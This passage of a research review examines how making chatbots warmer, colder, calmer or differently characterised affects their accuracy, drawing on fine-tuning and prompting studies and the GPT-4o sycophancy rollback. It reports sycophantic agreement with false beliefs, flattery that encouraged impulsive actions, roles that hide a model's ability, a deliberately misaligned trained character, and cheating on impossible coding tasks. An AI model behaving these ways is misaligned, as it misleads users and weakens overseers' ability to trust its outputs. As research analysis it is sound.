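The abstract's range is also higher than the 7.43-point average for ordinary questions. Ibrahim and colleagues don't specify which conditions the range covers, but it presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question, since even the averages for sad or mistaken users are 11 to 12 points.

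The paper reports two different 60% figures. The first is the relative increase in errors: on average across the four tasks, warm models made 60.3% more errors than the original models. This average is high because some tasks started with very few errors. Adding 5 percentage points to an error rate of 4% more than doubles it, whereas adding 8 points to a rate of 35% raises it by less than a quarter. The second figure describes the gap in error rates between warm and original models, which was 60% larger when users expressed sadness (11.9 points compared with 7.43).

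The press also reported that warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with false beliefs. This figure is compatible with the average increase of 11 points in the table if the original models made errors on about 27% of those questions.

### What the Oxford controls rule out

The warm models did about as well as the originals on the general benchmarks MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A model can evidently retain arithmetic and multiple-choice knowledge while giving worse answers to factual questions in conversation. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

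The models refused harmful requests about as often as before, but resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, may be more fragile. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak. They suspect the cause is how researchers build the training data, and propose rewriting the user's side of the conversations to be disagreeable while the assistant stays warm and calms things down. The training data then includes examples of warmth that don't involve giving in.

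The most important control was cold retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues had the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, and trained Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Qwen and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, and Llama improved slightly. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

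This makes it unlikely that retraining on these conversations was enough to cause the errors in those three models, but the control has some gaps. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in directness as well as warmth, and directness could itself improve accuracy. They also trained the cold version of GPT-4o with a learning rate less than half that of the warm one, because cold training was less stable. They made no cold versions of Mistral Small or Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama 3.1 8B was the only model with a clear loss on MMLU.

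The researchers also instructed the three models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy often fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The largest were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 3.1 70B, both when users stated false beliefs. An instruction doesn't change the weights, so the models can't have forgotten anything. These drops are therefore good evidence that asking for warmth can reduce accuracy by itself, at least when the user is wrong.

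### Why adding warmth and removing it are different tests

Removing warmth could reduce a model's accuracy even though adding warmth also reduces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80% of questions correctly at its normal level of warmth and 73% when it is much warmer. Accuracy might rise steadily as warmth falls, so a cold model would do better than the original. Or accuracy might peak at the normal level, because post-training adjusted the model's other behaviour to it, and fall in both directions. Sun and colleagues found a peak of this kind for emotion settings in Qwen3-8B.

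Researchers need a model that is less warm than the original to distinguish between these possibilities, so the cold models are more relevant to trait removal than the warm ones. Their results suggest that a chatbot doesn't need its usual warm manner to answer factual questions accurately. Developers could probably make a model of this size sound more neutral without making it less reliable on such questions.

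Ibrahim and colleagues report MMLU and GSM8K results for the warm models but not the cold ones. They also didn't test whether a cold model still detects when a user is in distress, or whether it asks fewer questions about what the user needs. Cold retraining rewards a different style of reply, so it may leave the model's internal representation of warmth largely intact. Ablating that representation could have quite different effects.

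### Retraining without changing the tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that retraining itself caused most of the damage that others have attributed to warmth. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source as the Oxford study and used them to train three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites of ChatGPT's replies and another on the original replies.

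The table gives the change in score from the model before retraining, averaged over the three models.

| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| MedQA | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |
| GSM8K | −13.3 points | −8.0 points |

The models lost about 6 points on the three factual tests, whichever replies they learned from. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between long, informal conversations and the short factual questions in the tests. Without the second version, the whole loss might have looked like an effect of warmth.

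This seems to contradict the cold control, but the two studies tested different situations. The Oxford researchers used about a tenth as many conversations and made cold versions only of larger models, which may forget less. GPT-4o also wrote their cold replies, while the unchanged replies came from the version of ChatGPT in use when users shared the conversations. Training a newer model to imitate older replies can make it worse, a problem Irpan and colleagues tried to avoid in their work on sycophancy. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, but the Oxford researchers made no cold version of it, so retraining could explain much of that model's loss in both studies.

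Shi and colleagues can't say much about whether warmth increases sycophancy. Llama already gave the sycophantic answer about 96% of the time on their test before retraining, so the rate had little room to rise.

They also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resemble the test questions. Warm retraining on this set lowered scores on the three factual tests by only about half a point on average. But training on similar questions may have offset some of the damage, and these models didn't become much warmer. On a five-point scale for answers to mental-health questions, two of them gained 0.14 and 0.09 points and the third lost 0.39. After warm retraining on the shared conversations, two of the models had gained 0.81 and 0.94 points.

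One result from this training set suggests that warmth does matter. The researchers wrote another version of the replies that was direct on maths, firm with mistaken users, professional on medicine and warm only for emotional support. They tested honesty with MASK, which checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict its beliefs.

| Model | Warm everywhere | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|
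| Llama 3.1 8B | −23 points | −8 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 points | +20 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −13 points | −6 points |

Both versions answer the same prompts, so a mismatch between training and test questions can't explain the difference. The test has only 125 items, which makes the smaller gaps uncertain. The firm replies may also have taught honesty directly. If so, the warm models did worse only because they lacked that training. Still, the title's claim that empathy isn't to blame seems too strong when applied to honesty under pressure.

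Shi and colleagues found that the effect of instructions varied a lot between models. An instruction to be warm in every situation lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same instruction halved accuracy on medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%, but raised the GSM8K score from 39.0% to 64.6%. They think the longer prompt helped Llama lay out its reasoning, in which case the gain had little to do with warmth.

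The Oxford researchers have become more cautious. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) titled their July preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, but the title of the published paper says only that such training "can" reduce accuracy.

### Making Gemma calmer

Removing expressed distress tests trait removal more directly than adding warmth does. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tried to provoke distress in nine models by giving them a task and then repeatedly rejecting their answers. Many tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without ever producing 150. The researchers falsely told the models that a solution existed. Another model rated the negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10.

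In eight-turn conversations, over 70% of runs with Gemma 3 27B contained strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more), compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and its most extreme replies broke down into capital letters, apologies and crying emojis.

Rejection was the main cause of the distress. When the researchers replaced "No, that's not right" with "Continue", the distress scores stayed flat, even though the puzzles were still impossible. Gemma's own earlier replies also made the distress worse. By the fifth turn, about 80% of replies to the puzzles showed strong negative emotion, but only about 14% did when the researchers hid the model's previous answers.

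Much of Gemma's tendency toward distress seems to come from its post-training. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models continued frustrated text in broadly similar ways. Post-training then made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less so. Several capable models show almost no distress, which suggests that it isn't necessary for general capability.

To train Gemma to be calmer, the researchers collected calm replies by adding reassuring remarks to the prompts and keeping the replies that scored 0 or 1. They then deleted the reassurance from the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 of these replies, mixed with 500 ordinary ones, did not reduce distress. Fine-tuning on another set of calm replies, written in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it.

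Soligo and colleagues think this happened partly because the fine-tuned models wrote more. On puzzles with hostile or disappointed feedback, the average reply grew from 447 words to 836, or to 1,074 with the teacher data. The replies also contained more prose and fewer calculations, which left more room for emotional remarks.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) worked much better. The researchers paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same questions and trained the model on them once. The average share of replies with strong negative emotion across all their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. Distress also fell on ordinary questions, although every training example was a number puzzle.

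The form of DPO's training objective suggests another reason for its success. For a calm reply $c$ and a frustrated reply $f$, training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \log\frac{\pi(f)}{\pi_0(f)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, $\pi_0$ is the probability from the frozen original, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss depends on the difference between the two replies, so whatever they have in common mostly cancels out. Supervised fine-tuning makes no such comparison and trains the model to reproduce everything in the calm reply. One of the "calm" examples includes the words "I feel terrible", although it scored 0 for negative emotion. Supervised training would make that phrase more likely, whereas DPO would mainly reinforce how the example differs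 from the more frustrated reply it is paired with.

### What the calmer Gemma could still do

Soligo and colleagues were concerned that the calmer model might have learned to give up on hard problems, so they tested it on competition mathematics (AIME and part of MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) and TruthfulQA. They report no reductions in scores after DPO. They also found no deterioration on EmoBench, so the model seems to understand emotions as well as before.

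These tests are harder than MMLU, and competition problems require long reasoning. But they don't involve a user who keeps rejecting the answer, and Gemma showed little distress until that happened, so the original and the calmer model may behave almost identically on them. A more informative test would give both models solvable puzzles, reject their first wrong attempts, and count how many they eventually solve. The calmer model might well do better, since a model whose output has broken down into emojis is no longer working on the puzzle.

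### Hiding an emotion and no longer representing it

A model could stop expressing distress in at least two ways. It might write a calm reply while an internal representation of distress still influences its decisions. Or situations that once produced that internal state might no longer do so. The difference matters for capability as well as safety. If the state is still there, a steady benchmark score shows that the model can do the tasks without expressing distress, but not whether its reasoning uses the representation.

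Soligo and colleagues investigated whether the DPO training had merely taught the model to filter emotional words out of its replies. They repeated the training but let it change only some of the layers. If the model had only learned to filter words, changing the late layers might have been enough. Changing only the last 20 layers, which are closest to the output, didn't reduce distress effectively, but changing only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as changing every layer.

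They also estimated the emotions represented inside the model. A model ends its computation by turning its final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The same conversion can be applied to earlier layers, as a rough guide to which words the activation favours there. The researchers found about 1,200 tokens that name or describe six basic emotions. In simplified form, their score for an emotion at a given layer is

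$$s = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{\ell_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens for that emotion and $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$. The mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ come from ordinary conversations. A score of 1 therefore means that the words for that emotion are, on average, one standard deviation more favoured than usual. The researchers also removed changes that affected random words in the same way.

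In one frustrated conversation, the original Gemma's anger score averaged 0.6 by the end of the first turn, and sadness later became the dominant emotion. When the calmer model processed the same text, neither emotion's average exceeded 0.2. Across 12 conversations, the peak score for negative emotions in the middle layers was about 1.5 in the original and 0.5 in the calmer model. The original's scores were raised before any emotion appeared in the text.

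This measure's main limit is that it relies on emotional words. DPO trained the model to make frustrated text less likely, so the logits of words like "frustrated" should fall even if some other pattern in the activations still represents frustration. Such a state can affect behaviour without showing in the text, as Sofroniew and colleagues found with desperation in Claude. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent record of hidden emotions to check their measure against.

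The layer experiment isn't decisive either. The middle layers could contain both the emotion and the choice of how to present the assistant, and changing only that choice might be enough to make the replies calm. A stronger test would compute emotion directions from stories, as other researchers have done, and measure them before and after DPO. It would also check whether the calmer Gemma cheats on impossible programming tasks as often as the original. If it does, this would suggest that DPO hadn't removed whatever drives the cheating.

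The calmer model rarely becomes distressed by itself, but DPO didn't delete its capacity for distress. When the researchers gave it the beginning of an extremely frustrated reply and let it continue, 38% of its continuations still showed strong negative emotion, which is lower than the original chatbot's rate and similar to that of Gemma before post-training. Together with the EmoBench result, this suggests that DPO changed when the assistant becomes distressed and left the model's general knowledge of distress in place. The benchmark scores are therefore evidence about removing a tendency toward distress, but they provide little evidence about what deleting the emotion representations would do.

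### Training a whole character

Developers can also change many traits at once. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic, nonchalant, sycophantic and misaligned ones. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model generated replies in character, and the researchers used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer these to its own. The smaller model then generated 10,000 reflections on its new character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those too.

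The trained characters persisted better than prompted or steered ones when users told the model to stop role-playing. A judge model rated the trained replies more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model trained.

The researchers tested general capability for three characters: the loving one, the misaligned one, and a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths and puts humanity's welfare first. They used TruthfulQA, MMLU, science questions (ARC-Challenge) and two tests of everyday reasoning about language (WinoGrande and HellaSwag). The table shows the average change in percentage points across all five tests, with the change on TruthfulQA alone in brackets.

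| Character | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loving | −1.3 (−0.5) | +1.0 (−7.3) | +1.6 (+2.7) |
| Flourishing | −2.4 (−3.0) | +1.5 (−6.8) | +1.1 (+0.6) |
| Misaligned | −10.1 (−11.8) | −3.9 (−19.1) | −3.5 (−8.1) |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training doesn't reduce capability, except for the misaligned character. The averages support this, but Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA with both benign characters. That loss is roughly four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen's averages look good mainly because its WinoGrande score rose by 8 to 11 points with every character, including the misaligned one. Since this gain doesn't depend on the character, it probably comes from the retraining itself or from the test's scoring method.

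These results don't show that warmth in particular caused the loss in Qwen. The flourishing character is candid, yet it lost almost as much on TruthfulQA as the loving one. In Llama, the flourishing character lost more than the loving one on every test except WinoGrande and HellaSwag, where their losses were similar.

The misaligned character's capability losses are easier to explain, because its instructions encourage plausible but misleading advice and many of its training replies contained subtle errors. Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, while Qwen's barely changed. On the persona account, Llama could have kept its knowledge while portraying a character who gives wrong answers. Asking it to answer as an honest expert would test this.

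### Comparing the effects and the controls

The studies differ in how well they separate a change of trait from the effects of retraining.

| Study | Change | Effect on tests | Control for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warmer | 7.4 points more factual errors; MMLU and GSM8K mostly steady | Cold retraining of three of the five models |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Colder | Between 3 points more errors and 13 fewer | Warm retraining on the same conversations |
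| Shi and colleagues | Warmer | About 6 points lower on three factual tests | Unchanged replies, with about the same loss |
| Soligo and colleagues | Calmer | No reported reductions | No neutral retraining |
| Maiya and colleagues | Loving character | Average change of −1.3 to +1.6 points | Other characters, but no neutral retraining |

A control for retraining matters most when scores fall, because researchers need it to explain the loss. If scores hold steady, it matters more whether the tests could have detected a loss. The character study is the weakest of the four by that standard, because its models only had to assign probabilities to short answers, without writing out any reasoning. Earlier experiments found that such tests can miss serious damage. The calmer Gemma was tested on much harder problems, but not in the situations where it used to become distressed. The cold models wrote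 full answers, including to sad and mistaken users, so their results are the best evidence here that a model can lose some warmth without becoming less accurate.

None of these experiments both removes warmth and tests reasoning thoroughly. Maiya and colleagues have published the weights of all their characters, including the nonchalant and sarcastic ones, which are probably less warm than the original assistants. Other researchers could test these models on GSM8K and in long conversations. To find out how much of any loss comes from the character, they would also need to train a version on the same prompts with the model's ordinary replies.

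## What deployed chatbots show

An instruction such as "be direct and don't flatter the user" doesn't change a chatbot's weights, so forgetting can't explain a drop in test scores. Experiments with instructions are therefore a good way to measure how much a change of character can lower the ability a model displays. They also cover recent commercial models, whose activations outside researchers can't edit.

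### Expert roles

Telling a model to be an expert often lowers its scores on knowledge questions, whereas it should raise them if the model's character governed which abilities it used. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave 12 roles to six models. Overall accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model with no role correctly calculated that the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice is 35 in 36, but in the role of a maths expert it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong.

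Hu and colleagues suggest that giving a model a role puts it into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. The roles did help with tasks where format and tone matter. Ratings out of 10 rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text but fell by 0.65 for coding. In models trained on another model's worked solutions, every role improved reasoning, coding and science, whatever its speciality, so the extra text in the prompt explains the gains better than the role's expertise does.

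These results make it harder to check whether an edited model has kept an ability by asking it to answer as an expert mathematician. The instruction can itself lower the score by several points, so an apparently partial recovery might be a full one. A short instruction is probably safer than a long one.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested roles that real users had assigned. The researchers took requests from public chat logs, wrote one version of each with the role and one without, and added the same checkable rules to both, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns. The table shows the change the role caused, in percentage points of each scale.

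| Model | Following explicit rules | Correctness of expert claims | Depth of expert content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | −24.5 | +6.1 | +19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −28.9 | +9.1 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +4.5 | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +1.6 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

All eight models in the study broke more rules when they had a role. In the Qwen family, rule-following dropped slightly more in the largest model than in the smallest, so larger size didn't prevent the drop. The models can clearly follow such rules, since they did so more often without the role. One task was to write a hospital guideline on heart failure without commas. A cardiologist would normally use plenty of commas in such a guideline, so the role conflicts with the rule, and the models seem to favor the role more often than they should.

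*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found only small overall differences. The roles made answers seem more expert and better structured, but less readable and less direct. The gains in expertise were less uniform than the paper's summary suggests, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none. Another model graded the answers, so some of the gains could also reflect presentation.

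Ji and colleagues used IFEval's scoring method to check whether models followed rules, and found that instructions to adopt a role lowered every model's score. On IFEval itself, neuron edits by Chen and colleagues had raised scores by more than 10 points for every personality. The effect of a persona change on this kind of test evidently depends on how researchers make the change, so neither result is strong evidence about personas in general.

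### Roles that hide an ability

A model can also perform badly because it is playing a character who would. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a child's side of 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one conversation, the parent asks where Maxi will look for chocolate that he left in a cupboard and his mother moved to a drawer while he was away. Three-year-olds often fail this task, but most children can do it from the age of four. The simulated children, aged one to six, gave more correct answers and used more complex language as their stated age increased.

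When a model plays a three-year-old, it predicts what a child of that age would say, which makes the wrong answer more probable. The model may still represent the right answer internally. The same weights produce the right answer more often when the character is six, so the low score at three reflects the character rather than the network's limits. Milička and colleagues argue that capability tests always measure the character a model is portraying, and that developers could therefore underestimate a model.

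More recent models are worse at playing less able characters. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had taken. The pupils used as the target averaged 69%. Six models told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 96% and 98.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 97%, slightly higher than the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also reports that models struggle to "unknow" what they know when given a less educated persona.

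The word "typical" in the instruction may be part of the explanation. If 69% of pupils get a question right, the most common answer is the right one, and a model that always gives the most common answer will score close to 100%. Three-year-olds often get the chocolate question wrong, so the same strategy could produce a wrong answer. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

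Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils' results by restricting what the model could use. The model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, then answers from those alone. It did worse because it had less information, so it was actually less able to do the task rather than pretending to be.

This is fairly reassuring for someone who wants to make a chatbot less warm. Playing a role lowers the ability a model displays when its training text strongly associates that kind of character with wrong answers, as it associates very young children with false beliefs. Blunt or unemotional people aren't known for making arithmetic mistakes. Steering could still produce a less able character, because it can push a model further than an instruction does and in directions that no instruction describes.

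### Neutral and blunt tone

Several studies have varied the tone of the user's question, with small and inconsistent results. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. ChatGPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly when the user was very polite and 84.8% when the user was very rude, a difference of two questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) used 570 questions and ran each version ten times. GPT-4o averaged 87.8% with neutral wording and 89.0% with rude wording, a difference of about seven questions.

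*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the reverse. In 27 of 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts, models did better with neutral or very polite wording. Some differences were statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, but none were for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, tested four models and also found that the effect differed between them. These experiments are only indirect evidence about removing a trait, because they change how the user writes and don't control the model's own manner.

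Shi and colleagues changed the model's manner instead. In one of their eight instructions, they told the model to be accurate and concise and to avoid emotional language, pleasantries and supportive remarks. In three others they asked for increasing amounts of warmth, and in another they asked for warmth only on emotional topics. The table gives some results for GPT-4o-mini. Honesty is the score on MASK, and another model rated empathy from 1 to 5.

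| Instruction | GSM8K | Coding | Honesty | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotional language | 91.5% | 68.7% | 12.0% | 3.67 |
| Light warmth | 89.6% | 67.1% | 21.6% | 3.91 |
| Moderate warmth | 87.8% | 83.7% | 33.6% | 4.18 |
| Extreme warmth | 86.1% | 83.9% | 51.2% | 4.73 |
| Warmth only where the topic is emotional | 90.4% | 80.9% | 35.2% | 3.35 |

On GSM8K, the unemotional model did best, and each increase in warmth lowered the score by about two points. But the unemotional model scored 15 points lower than the extremely warm one on coding problems, a gap of over three standard errors that is unlikely to be chance. The gap may have little to do with warmth, however, because the model also reached 83.9% when instructed to put accuracy first and warmth second. The sudden jump in the coding score between light and moderate warmth looks more like a change in how the model presents its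 code than a change in programming ability.

The honesty results are even harder to attribute to tone. Extreme warmth raised the score from 12% to 51%, but the instruction to put accuracy first raised it further, to 66%. In Llama 3.1 8B, all three levels of warmth lowered honesty slightly, and GSM8K scores showed no clear trend as warmth increased. The instructions also differ in length and detail. Shi and colleagues didn't compare them with giving no instruction, so the experiment can't show whether asking for an unemotional manner improves on the default.

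### Instructions against sycophancy

Instructions that target sycophancy can make a model less informative. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao on questions where the user had stated a false belief. An instruction against sycophancy often reduced the share of answers that changed from correct to incorrect, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But in DeepSeek and Doubao, it increased the share that changed from correct to uncertain, by up to 9.4 points. When these two models answered without reasoning first, about a fifth of their previously correct answers became uncertain once the researchers added the instruction.

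The models had just given the correct answer with the user's false belief already in the prompt. So they still have the knowledge, but the instruction has made them less likely to state it firmly. A benchmark that counts "I'm not sure" as wrong would record this as a loss of factual ability. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the problem in all three.

Such effects are difficult to trace when an instruction combines several demands. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people evaluate sycophantic AI in everyday tasks, includes an "objective" persona. Under this persona, the model must correct the user directly, hold its position under social pressure and point out flawed assumptions, but also admit uncertainty and suggest that the user verify some claims. If people like this persona less, the reason could be that it contradicts them or that it hedges.

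*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models available in late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the most capable at the time. It distinguishes two kinds of failure in long conversations: sycophancy, and a failure of "calibrated validation", where the model doesn't give a user the acknowledgement that the situation deserves. With an ordinary instruction, models were often sycophantic but rarely withheld deserved acknowledgement, and seven of the eight did so in at most 5.5% of cases.

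An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy clearly in every model, but also made failures of validation more common. *FIGS* calls this the "paternalism trap". On a smaller set of 200 scenarios, a different accuracy instruction, only three sentences long, had the same side effect in three of four models. In two of them, the side effect persisted even when the instruction explicitly allowed warmth. (Results for validation are noisier than those for sycophancy, since repeating the test moved the failure rate by 4 to 11 points.)

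So sycophancy persists in very capable models, and an instruction can reduce it within minutes. *FIGS* found a drawback in conversation, but it didn't test mathematics or coding, so it can't show whether the same instruction affects those.

### The GPT-4o and GPT-5 releases

The best-documented case of a company removing sycophancy from a working product is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions, which it says mitigated much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

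The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

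Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. A model can therefore become much more sycophantic without ordinary capability tests showing a problem. We would expect this if sycophancy and capability were largely separable, but OpenAI published no scores for the two versions, and its tests could have missed a small change in capability.

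OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and reported that it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, notes that the GPT-5 system card (the safety report published with the model) describes a post-training reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy. Many users complained that the new model felt cold, and OpenAI later adjusted its tone. The Indian Express reports that the company retired GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in February 2026. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* described users who found recent versions less constantly agreeable than GPT-4o, and a Reddit debate over whether the flattery had declined.

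OpenAI acknowledges a link between warmth and sycophancy, though it hasn't described them as inseparable. Its first post on the episode says that desirable qualities, such as trying to be useful or supportive, can have unintended side effects. Anthropic has more direct evidence from Claude, where weakening the "loving" concept made replies less sycophantic but harsher. The complaints about GPT-5 look like the same pattern in a released product, but users might also have disliked shorter replies, a different writing style or the loss of a familiar chatbot.

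Release histories can't isolate the effect of removing a trait, because companies change the data, the network, the training and the persona at the same time. In a hypothetical case, if reducing sycophancy lowered a model's score on a reasoning test by 2 points and better training raised it by 10, the new model would score 8 points higher and the loss would be hidden. A higher score in a less sycophantic successor does show that a model can reach that level of capability without its predecessor's sycophancy, but the reduction may still have lowered the score.

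The withdrawn update and the version it replaced make a cleaner comparison than GPT-4o and GPT-5 because both are versions of the same model, but they differed in more than one reward signal. OpenAI says it tests many adjustments independently before combining them, so it may have models that differ only in the reward from user feedback. Publishing capability scores for such a pair would give outsiders better evidence than further releases would. After the episode, OpenAI also proposed offering a choice of default personalities, which could provide another comparison if they use the same weights and differ only in their instructions.

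### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

Conversation is one of a chatbot's capabilities, so a model that can no longer comfort a grieving user has lost something people use it for, even if it solves every problem on GSM8K. Conversation is also harder to score than mathematics. The most common measures are which reply people prefer, how empathetic they find it and whether the advice helps them, and these can give conflicting results.

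The GPT-4o episode clearly shows that the replies people prefer may not be the ones that benefit them. OpenAI's trial recorded thumbs up and down, choices between pairs of replies, and usage, and the sycophantic version seemed to do well by these measures. The company later called the release "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model exploiting its evaluators' quirks, so that its replies look preferable without being better. Users also favoured the sycophantic model before anyone had used it for long, whereas harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear.

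Removing sycophancy could therefore lower a model's approval rating while making its advice more useful. The study of personal conflicts that ScienceAlert described is consistent with this, since an over-affirming chatbot left people less willing to repair their relationships. A fall in user ratings after an edit is weak evidence of damage unless researchers also measure an outcome, such as whether users made better decisions or held correct beliefs afterwards.

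Shi and colleagues asked people to rate the empathy of different replies to the same question. Their scores differed a lot, but they generally agreed on which of two replies was more empathetic. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, picked the same reply as people 78% of the time. The friend-or-stranger measure of warmth that Ibrahim and colleagues used alongside human raters matched people's judgments only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Sounding like a friend is evidently different from seeming to understand someone's feelings, so a developer might be able to reduce one and keep the other.

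Telling a model to hold back warmth can make it less warm even in conversations that need warmth. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to avoid unnecessary warmth but to acknowledge feelings on sensitive topics, its empathy rating on mental-health questions was 3.35, lower than the 3.67 it got when they banned emotional language altogether. The test has only 100 distinct questions and uses a model as the judge, so the exact gap is uncertain. But *FIGS* found a similar problem in much newer models. Developers who reduce warmth should check emotional conversations separately, even if the instruction makes an exception for them.

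Many real questions are partly factual and partly emotional. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after 1,664 test questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes treated the question as an emergency and directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. The model still had the medical knowledge, since it did better on the same questions without the remarks. The same remarks raised its score on GSM8K math problems by 11 points, so emotion in the prompt doesn't always make the model reason worse.

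A less emotionally responsive model might answer more of those medical questions correctly, but it might also fail to offer crisis support to someone who needs it. Accuracy on the medical questions would detect only the first change, and a rating of empathy might detect only the second.

### Emotional scores and general scores across models

Models that do well on general benchmarks also tend to do well on tests of emotional understanding such as EQ-Bench. Scale could explain this correlation, because a larger network trained on more text will usually improve at both arithmetic and predicting how a character feels. The correlation is sometimes taken as a sign that general ability depends on emotional understanding, but it could appear even if there were no such dependence.

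The tests also require some of the same skills. A model that reads the dialogue carelessly or ignores the answer format will lose points on EQ-Bench whether or not it understands emotions. It would do badly on MMLU-Pro and IFEval for the same reasons.

Results from Shi and colleagues illustrate how a pattern across models can differ from the pattern within a single model. The table gives the scores they reported for three models before any retraining.

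| Model | GSM8K | Empathy of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 3.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 3.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 3.95 |

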